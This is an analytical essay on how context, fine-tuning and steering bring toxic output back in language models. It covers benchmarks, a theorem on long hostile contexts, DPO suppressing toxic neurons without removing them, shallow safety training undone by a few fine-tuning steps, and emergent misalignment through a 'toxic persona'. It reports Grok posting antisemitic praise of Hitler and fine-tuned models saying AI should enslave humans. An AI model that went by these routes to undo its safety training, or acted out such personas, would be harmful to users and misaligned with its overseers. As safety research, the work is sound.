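| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web marker | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia marker | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Toxic prompts had a large effect in all five rows. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the version of GPT-2 in the test, but its results were almost the same. The CTRL rows also fit the mixture account. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia marker made CTRL's output clearly less toxic than the web marker did. With a prompt from the web, the gap was small, as one would expect if a dozen words of text can outweigh a label.

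A model's toxicity on ordinary civil text should be lower than the table's figures for non-toxic prompts suggest. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only 22,000 of the first halves were. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must come from sentences that score as toxic when complete. Many of these prompts probably stop just before an insult, which makes them riskier than a typical harmless sentence.

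Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to produce at least one highly toxic continuation, scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A quotation mark can prime a model for toxic text, presumably because it introduces speech, and speech on the web is ruder than the prose around it.

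Toxic prompts can also prime a model after attempts to make it less toxic. When Gehman and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 on non-toxic documents, its toxicity probability fell from 0.33 to 0.09 without a prompt, but only from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts. The further pretrained model was therefore more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic prompt than the original was with no prompt. Although this was not safety training, it shows that testing such a model without hostile context can be misleading.

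### Why the human sentences show no such link

In the original human-written sentences, the toxicity of the first half had almost no correlation with that of the second (*r* = −0.08). If toxic text makes more toxic text likely, the correlation should be positive. Gehman and colleagues concluded that toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence. The way they chose the sentences could also explain much of the result.

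To see how, suppose (again with invented numbers) that 2% of sentences on the web have a toxic first half. The second half is toxic in 20% of those sentences and about 1.6% of the rest. The correlation between the halves is then about 0.18. 0.4% of all sentences are toxic in both halves, 1.6% only in the first, 1.6% only in the second, and 96.4% in neither.

Now draw a sample in which half of the sentences contain a toxic half and half do not. Nearly all the clean sentences drop out, and the sample looks like this:

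| | Second half toxic | Second half clean |
|---|---|---|
| First half toxic | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| First half clean | 22.2% | 50.0% |

The second half of a sentence is still toxic 20% of the time after a toxic first half, but it is now toxic 31% of the time after a clean one, because the sample contains so many sentences that are toxic only at the end. The correlation is now about −0.11, even though the people who wrote the sentences followed toxic openings with toxic text far more often than they did clean openings. The near-zero correlation in RealToxicityPrompts is therefore weak evidence against priming.

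The models' continuations do not have this problem, because they were not used to choose the sentences. But toxic text is far more common in the sample's prompts than in ordinary text, and this wide spread of prompt toxicity makes the correlation between prompt and output toxicity look stronger than it would be in normal use.

### Longer prompts and aligned models

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models, including aligned ones, in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* to see whether the link survives later training. They collected 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages by cutting web documents in half, and ran the models on up to 5,000 per language. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, over 30 times the length of those in RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote ten continuations of up to 512 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored them.

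| Type of model | Correlation of prompt and continuation toxicity | Low-toxicity prompts only | High-toxicity prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.65 | not given | not given |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-trained | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

In a straight-line fit, prompt toxicity accounts for about 42% of the variation in continuation toxicity for base models, 19% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for preference-trained ones (the squared correlations). Later training seems to weaken priming by about half on this measure. The three groups of models also differed in size and pretraining data, so later training may not explain the whole difference.

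The breakdown by prompt suggests why preference training goes with a higher correlation, even though it usually comes after instruction tuning. Preference-trained models matched small differences among civil prompts more closely than instruction-tuned models did, but their correlation on highly toxic prompts was slightly lower. Jain and colleagues conclude that preference-trained models are better protected against highly toxic prompts. That is plausible, since a model that refused every such prompt would have a correlation near zero. But a model that answered them all with equally severe abuse would too, so interpreting the correlation also requires the average level of toxicity.

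The averages support some protection. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and the other two groups scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, with almost no difference between them. Individual models differed far more than the group averages did. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 0.078, while Pythia-6.9B, a base model, averaged 0.328. Jain and colleagues found that the choice of preference method made little difference among models trained on the same data.

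Jain and colleagues' tests of the Pythia models, which share the same pretraining data but differ in size, are also relevant to the mixture account. Models with at least a billion parameters were more toxic than the smallest model, which has 70 million, though the increase levelled off at around 2.8 billion. They suggest that toxicity is a rare pattern that only large enough models capture. If so, better pretraining could make a base model more sensitive to hostile contexts because it predicts them better.

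PolygloToxicityPrompts uses halved web documents as prompts, which are not typical of what people send to chatbots. Multilingual models wrote less toxic text in response to real user messages than to these documents. The benchmark is therefore better for measuring how strongly a model responds to toxic context than for estimating how much toxicity users see.

All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be much harder to prime. Becker and colleagues got no hate speech from GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b, even with prompts that asked for something negative. That is strong evidence about how these models handle requests, but a model that handles requests well could still produce toxic text when it continues a long hostile document.

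### Can a long enough context always bring toxicity back?

In the table of invented numbers, lowering the prior of hostile forums only delayed the return of toxicity. Wolf and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. The theorem requires more than its popular version, which holds that a long enough context can bring out bad behaviour in any model that has some chance of it.

It gives every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and writes the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component *P*₋ and a well-behaved component *P*₊:

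*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

There are three conditions:

- The weight α of the bad component is above zero.
- The bad component's expected score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the context.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text that comes from the bad component, each further sentence favours that component over the good one by a factor of more than *e*^β on average (a geometric mean), however long the text gets.

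Then for any small ε there is a context of about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The proof relies on the same reweighting as the forum example. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the context, and a small α is soon overcome.

If each hostile passage in the example counts as one sentence, a factor of 50 corresponds to a β of about 3.9. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of 1.9 sentences for a prior of 2% and 3.1 for a prior of 0.02%, so making the bad component a hundred times rarer adds only 1.2 sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 for traits such as agreeableness in Llama models. That would put the weight of the bad component between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, yet contexts of a few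 sentences shifted Llama-2-13B-Chat towards the unwanted trait.

These estimates are rough because nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so the team used separately trained models as stand-ins. The team did not test toxicity this way. The same method gave a β about five times larger for the aligned model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right context. Two traits and a pair of stand-in models are limited evidence for this conjecture.

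The theorem's most doubtful condition is that the bad component stays bad in every context. A model might write a toxic sentence once in a million, at random and regardless of context. No context can raise that chance, because the model has no component that is reliably toxic over a long text. A model could also behave badly in some contexts and recover in others. Occasional toxicity is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply.

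Training could also make the bad component less toxic, as in the last column of the earlier table. A long context would then bring out only the milder behaviour that remains. The condition that the components stay distinguishable could fail too, if the well-behaved component learned to predict hostile text accurately while still answering it civilly. Additional hostile text would then be weaker evidence of which component was at work.

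Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable context exists. It does not estimate how often users would come across one, and the length it gives could exceed a model's input limit. It covers only the next sentence, not a whole reply. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. A longer protective instruction from the developer makes the required context proportionally longer, while picking the best of *n* replies adds only log *n*/β sentences. They leave out methods that change activations while the model runs, and their best-of-*n* result does not cover a separate filter that can block every reply.

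The result on conversations is closer to everyday use. A model's own civil replies become part of the context and make further civil replies more likely, so the user has to supply more hostile text to overcome their effect. The same priming should also work against safety, with one toxic reply making another more likely.

### Grok in July 2025

Something like this may have happened to Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the name to a character in the video game Wolfenstein and reported that Grok later called its use of the name "pure satire".

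xAI published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its answer. Another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. A third told it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

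According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI also said that Grok had prioritized matching earlier posts over responding responsibly. If this is right, hateful posts in the context made hateful replies more likely, as in priming, and the instruction to match their tone strengthened the effect. In the mixture account, the instruction directed the model to write as another member of the thread, which its safety training was meant to prevent.

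Priming is probably not the whole explanation. The instruction about offending people encourages offensive replies whatever the thread contains. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, which are hard to blame on hateful posts in the same thread. Musk instead emphasised that Grok followed instructions too readily, calling it "too compliant to user prompts", as CBS News reported. The explanation that old instructions were at fault comes from the company responsible for the failure, and it does not separate the effect of the hateful posts from that of the instructions. Separating them would require running the same instructions on civil and hateful threads and comparing the replies.

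CBS News also noted that Grok sometimes admitted an error and then returned to antisemitic comments later in the same conversation. Its earlier posts may still have been priming it, but the faulty instructions were also still in place and could have had the same effect.

A later problem with Grok 4, a new version of the model, began with a harmless question, without a hostile user or an instruction about tone. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, and gave that as its name. The model may just have treated the search result as a fact about itself, so this is not clear evidence of a toxic tendency. But it does show that a web search can bring toxic material into the context even when the question is harmless, and that this material can include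 the model's own past output.

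## What safety training changes inside a model

A model that writes less toxic text after safety training may still contain everything it learned about toxicity in pretraining. The training may have removed that knowledge or only suppressed it, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone. They have to look inside the model or measure how easily the training can be reversed.

| | Suppression predicts | Removal predicts |
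|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Those that promote toxic words stay nearly the same | Those that promote toxic words change until they no longer do so |
| Activations | The toxic parts are less active, but still produce toxic text when something activates them | Activating the same parts no longer produces toxic text |
| Cost of bringing toxicity back | Much lower than for a model that never had it | About the same as for a model that never had it |

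The last row is the deciding test, because removing toxicity means making it as hard to bring back as it would be to teach to a new model. The other two rows are indirect evidence, since a small change to the parameters could in principle disable a mechanism and a large change could leave it working. Training could also have a partial effect, making toxicity harder to bring back than before but still easier than teaching it to a new model.

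### How direct preference optimisation works

Much of the evidence on toxicity comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains on a prompt *x* with two replies, a preferred one *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. The loss for one such pair is

*L* = −log σ(*m*)

*m* = β × [log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₋|*x*))]

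Here π is the model in training, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gives to the whole reply *y* after the prompt *x*. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO. The developer chooses β, a positive number that is often 0.1. The function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^−*m*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The scaled margin *m* measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

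Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−*m*) × [∇log π(*y*₊|*x*) − ∇log π(*y*₋|*x*)]

where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The bracket therefore makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected reply less probable, and σ(−*m*) sets how hard the step pushes. Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so *m* is 0 and the weight is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Once *m* reaches 4, the weight is 1/(1 + e^4) ≈ 0.018, about a twenty-eighth of what it was. The push never stops completely, but a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues included this weight for a reason: without it, training could make the model's text degenerate.

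With β at 0.1, a margin of 4 means that the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e^40, or about 10^17. This change is spread over whole replies. If both replies are 64 tokens long, it is enough for each token of the preferred reply to become 37% more probable and each token of the rejected reply 27% less probable. Modest changes at each token can therefore bring the loss close to zero without making toxic replies impossible. The loss also contains no term for contexts outside the training pairs.

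DPO uses the reference model to keep the new model close to the old one. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual RLHF goal of maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the new model's probabilities depart from the reference model's. They took the previous section's formula for the ideal result, with β in place of λ, and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, which gives the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is implicit, since the loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

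A larger β makes the tie stronger. If β is 0.5, the margin reaches 4 when the odds have risen by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so the push fades after a much smaller change. The tie applies to the model's output probabilities and only indirectly to its parameters. Very different parameters could in theory produce similar probabilities, but training starts from the old parameters and little pushes them far from there.

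### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of DPO inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and about 355 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The neuron compares the current activations *h* with its key, and adds a multiple of its value vector to them:

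*h* → *h* + Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, with *aᵢ* = *f*(*h·kᵢ*)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons, and *f* is a fixed function whose output is large when *h* and the key point the same way and near zero otherwise. Training sets *v*, while the strength *a* varies with the text. Adding a value vector makes some words more likely and others less so, which lets researchers list the words each vector promotes.

The team first trained a linear probe on about 560,000 of Jigsaw's labelled comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The team then kept the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One promoted mainly swear words, another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promoted "idiots" and "stupid".

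Steering GPT-2 along these directions changes how toxic its output is. On 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to bring out extremely toxic text, GPT-2's average Perspective toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average to 0.245, and subtracting a single toxic value vector lowered it to 0.305.

For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from PPLM, which used the probe to push the text towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, with little damage to the model's ability to predict text.

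Yet the parameters had barely changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means an identical direction). The toxic vectors had less effect because their average activation was lower. The activations that reached them had shifted away from the directions that activate them, a shift Lee and colleagues call an offset.

The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but most neurons in GPT-2 have a slightly negative activation when they are inactive. Multiplying a vector's change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so these changes contribute to the offset, and thousands of such small contributions add up.

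Lee and colleagues brought average toxicity back to 0.458, slightly above its original level, by making a small change inside the trained model, without further training. This is good evidence that safety training had suppressed the toxicity rather than removed its source. They did not compare the effort this took with the effort of teaching toxicity to a model that had never been toxic, but the change relies on existing toxic vectors, so it could not work in a model without them.

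The small change in parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee and colleagues trained for about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, with an optimiser that typically moves each parameter by about the learning rate per step. Even if every step had moved a parameter in the same direction, the total change would have been only about 0.0015. They hypothesise that the tie to the reference model kept the changes small and spread out, but a short training run at a low learning rate would also keep them small. The design may also have favoured toxic vectors as an explanation, because the same probe produced the rejected replies and selected the vectors to study.

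### Thousands of small shifts

If DPO works by keeping toxic neurons quiet, quieting those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then they used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. The table gives average scores on the same 1,199 prompts, this time from Detoxify.

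| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the score by 0.255, but patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it by only 0.008, about 3% of DPO's reduction. Across the four models, this share ranged from 2.5% to 24% and was highest in GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied.

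Yang and colleagues found the rest of the effect in four large groups of neurons, defined by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. After DPO, neurons that point towards toxicity were less active and those that point away from it were more active. Both changes reduce the total along the toxic direction. Patching all four groups in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the toxicity score to 0.278, about 85% of the way to the DPO result. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, patching lowered toxicity more than DPO did.

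These groups are broad. Together they contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, or 52% to 58% of all neurons. The remaining neurons contributed more to toxicity after DPO, and patching only those made every model more toxic. DPO thus shifts slightly more neurons away from toxicity than toward it.

A toy sum shows how such a surplus can equal one large change. Suppose the total along the toxic direction has to fall by 10. A single neuron could fall by 10. Alternatively, 100,000 neurons could each move by 0.001, with 55,000 going down and 45,000 going up:

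−(55,000 × 0.001) + (45,000 × 0.001) = −55 + 45 = −10

The result is the same, but no single neuron has changed noticeably. Any 256 of the falling neurons account for 0.256, or 2.6% of the net drop. All 55,000 together would lower the total by 55, more than the net drop, so patching only these helpful neurons can reduce the total further than DPO does.

Real toxicity scores follow the sum less neatly. When the team added the groups in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, the score fell from 0.496 to 0.488, then to 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. Each group has about 60,000 neurons, yet the first had almost no effect and the last had the largest. One likely reason is that the team always took the most probable next token. If a patch narrows a toxic word's lead but the word is still the most probable, the text doesn't change, so early patches may contribute to a drop that appears only with later ones. If so,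 the figure of 3% understates how much the toxic neurons contribute. Restoring the old activations of those neurons in the trained model would show by how much.

To check their explanation, Yang and colleagues edited activations directly, without any training. Changing about 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that lowers toxicity, brought Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as with DPO. However, the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

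### What DPO says about current safety training

The two teams agree on most points about how toxicity is suppressed. In all the models they studied, value vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their originals, a linear probe could detect toxicity, and DPO worked through small changes spread across many neurons. Both teams conclude that the models keep the capacity to produce toxic text after DPO.

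Lee and colleagues argue that the small changes lower toxicity by keeping the toxic vectors from activating. Yang and colleagues argue that this is a minor part of the effect, and that toxicity falls mainly because many small shifts add up along the toxic direction. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity easily, but that fits both explanations, because a strong enough push towards toxicity would outweigh the offset however the offset worked. The patching results favour Yang and colleagues' explanation, at least for the three larger models.

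Yang and colleagues also infer that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring harmful behaviour back, since DPO has only "thinly masked" it. They did not test this. The toy sum suggests that an effect spread over 100,000 neurons is hard to undo by disturbing a few of them at random, but easier to undo with changes that push many neurons the same way, as further training can. They also simplify by treating toxicity as a single direction. When they split it into three directions in GPT-2 medium, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one and away from it along another.

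The four models the two teams studied differ from those that companies now release. They were base models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the teams trained them further only on pairs of text continuations in which the preferred text was harmless but was not a refusal. Commercial safety training covers many kinds of harm over several stages and usually teaches the model to refuse. Yang and colleagues predict that supervised training and RLHF would work through similar distributed shifts. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) changed mainly the late layers when done without anything to keep the model close to the original.

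Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that full safety training reorganises the parameters behind harmful output, and does so increasingly over the successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3. The DPO experiments therefore show that training can make a model much less toxic while barely changing the mechanism that produces toxic output, but not that every training method leaves that mechanism intact.

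### Training that acts on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied chat models with full safety training and argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. When given 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

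They then tested how much of the safety came from those openings. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so safety training only has to make the opening likely.

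Qi and colleagues tested whether real training takes this shortcut by comparing the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was far higher at the first few tokens than later on, where the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Consistent with this, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% once an answer was past its usual opening.

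The DPO loss shows how training can mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply. The loss depends only on the total probability of each reply, so a few tokens can account for the whole margin between the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose training makes each of the rejected reply's first four tokens e^10 (about 22,000) times less likely. With β at 0.1, this produces a margin of 4, and the factor scaling the gradient on all later tokens drops to 0.018. Qi and colleagues give similar reasons for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People who write example answers for fine-tuning almost never begin with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

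In the mixture account of priming, training that changes only the opening of a response is like lowering the prior probability of hostile sources, which a few hostile passages can overcome. But most of the harmful instructions did not ask for abusive language, so the evidence on toxicity is indirect.

Shallow training is also easy to reverse. In one test, six steps of further training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six steps would hardly be enough to teach so many kinds of harmful behaviour from nothing, though Qi and colleagues did not run the same steps on a model that had never learned any.

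Later work has mostly accepted the finding and tried to explain it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised training, RLHF and DPO all train early tokens more strongly than later ones, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a theorem to argue that once an answer is under way, the text so far largely determines what comes next, so the training signal is weak at late positions and the model stays close to its base version there.

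Other results show that safety training does not have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the change to later tokens and often made the model more robust. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), DPO with training examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to an answer, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment. The paper still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

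*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, provided researchers read them at certain special tokens. This information is available late in an answer, but standard training does little to connect it to what the model writes there.

### Narrow training and toxic personas

Training can also make an aligned model worse by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The answers were only code, with no abuse or comment. Afterwards, 20% of the model's sampled answers to eight unrelated questions were harmful or malicious, compared with 0% before. Some praised Nazi ideology, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1 the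 rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The eight questions probably exaggerate how widespread the behaviour was. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% for GPT-4o on a broader set of 48 questions. Misalignment is also broader than toxicity, since it includes politely worded advice to commit a crime.

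Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out why fine-tuning on insecure code made models malicious in general. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without turning malicious in general, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

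A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, so the effect does not require safety training. It gave misaligned answers more often than the aligned version of the same model did. But the team had to embed its questions in a coding task to get usable answers from the base model, which made it hard to distinguish insecure code from malice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied GPT-4o's internal activations to explain emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the model's activations from a few directions chosen from a set of about 2.1 million. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. The team compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

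The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over misalignment. In web text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better. The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

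Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including toxic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a toxic persona because that persona makes bad advice more probable. This also strengthens the persona's other habits, so the model becomes malicious on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. In the mixture account, fine-tuning raises the weight of a toxic source.

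This is a problem for the removal account, because insecure code contains no insults or praise of dictators, and a model that had lost such behaviour could hardly recover it from code. Safety training also offered little protection. Wang and colleagues repeated the supervised experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the safety-trained version also became misaligned, but less so than the version without safety training.

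Training the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Such a quick recovery looks like another switch between personas, and the toxic one may well remain available. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, although the models still gave no misaligned answers.

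Two studies from 2026 tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. In one, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning on harmful advice. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A link between the toxic persona and toxic web text is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that such text creates the persona, and the form of the training data clearly matters as well as its content.

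Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Editing the parameters after fine-tuning left the disposition in place, which Nadaf interprets as suppression without removal. The 0% result calls for some caution because blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow fine-tuning task. The Qwen model had also already been through instruction training, so the experiment cannot show that the directions originated in pretraining.

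*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart, rather than simply giving more weight to a toxic one. To separate the two explanations, the paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve how it answers as each of many personas. If the model still became malicious with its personas intact, the added weight on the toxic persona would be enough to explain the effect.

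## The argument that refusing harm requires the ability to produce it

Safety training left much of the machinery for toxic text in place in most of the models that researchers have opened up. One argument holds that this is unavoidable for any model that has to refuse harmful requests. It has five premises:

1. To refuse harmful content, a model must recognise it.
2. To recognise harmful content, the model must represent it internally.
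3. The model learns this representation from harmful content.
4. In a language model, whatever suffices for recognition also suffices, or nearly suffices, for generation.
5. If a model can generate something, someone can get the model to generate it.

The conclusion is that any model able to refuse harmful content has a weakness that others can exploit. The argument depends most on premise 4, because without that premise a model could know a great deal about abuse and still be unable to write any.

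### How a recogniser can become a generator

The strongest support for premise 4 comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a text on the condition that it is toxic:

p(text | toxic) = p(text) × p(toxic | text) / p(toxic)

Since p(toxic) is the same for every text, this simplifies to

p(text | toxic) ∝ p(text) × p(toxic | text)

A language model supplies the first factor, p(text), and a recogniser supplies the second. Together they define a generator of toxic text, even if nobody trained either of them to produce such text.

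The simplest way to use this identity is to draw many texts from the model and keep those the recogniser flags. Suppose 1% of the model's texts are toxic, and the recogniser flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are toxic, and the recogniser flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless texts. So 90 of the 189 flagged texts are toxic, or about 48%, compared with 1% before selection.

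PPLM, the steering method described earlier, is based on this identity. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, using classifiers with only about 1,000 parameters per attribute to guide a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Human raters found the intended sentiment, positive or negative, in 19.3% of GPT-2's ordinary samples. Using the classifier to pick the best of several samples raised this to 41.5%, and combining selection with steering raised it to 73.7%.

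Dathathri and colleagues designed PPLM partly to make text less toxic, but they acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could make it more toxic. Lee and colleagues later used it that way to generate the rejected replies for their DPO experiment. Their recogniser was a linear probe on GPT-2's own activations, so GPT-2 provided both the fluency and most of the recognition. This is a real case of what premise 4 describes.

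The identity also works in reverse. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning* (2022) describes an earlier method, GeDi, that builds a classifier from two language models by contrasting their predictions. If a text is 50 times likelier under a model of toxic writing than under a model of civil writing, and 1% of texts are toxic, the odds that this one is toxic are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. Turning a generator into a recogniser therefore takes little more than comparing two probabilities, while the reverse takes a search, which can require a lot of computation.

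### When toxic text is rare

How much work the search takes depends on how often the model writes toxic text by itself. Only this base rate varies in the table, and the recogniser stays the same.

| Base rate of toxic text | Share of flagged texts that are toxic | Texts drawn per toxic text found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1,111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 11,111 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0009% | 11 million |

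If only one in ten million of the model's texts were toxic, someone would have to read about 111,000 false alarms for every toxic text. A perfect recogniser would remove the false alarms, but the model would still have to write ten million texts on average to produce a toxic one, so selection can only find texts that the model is already reasonably likely to write.

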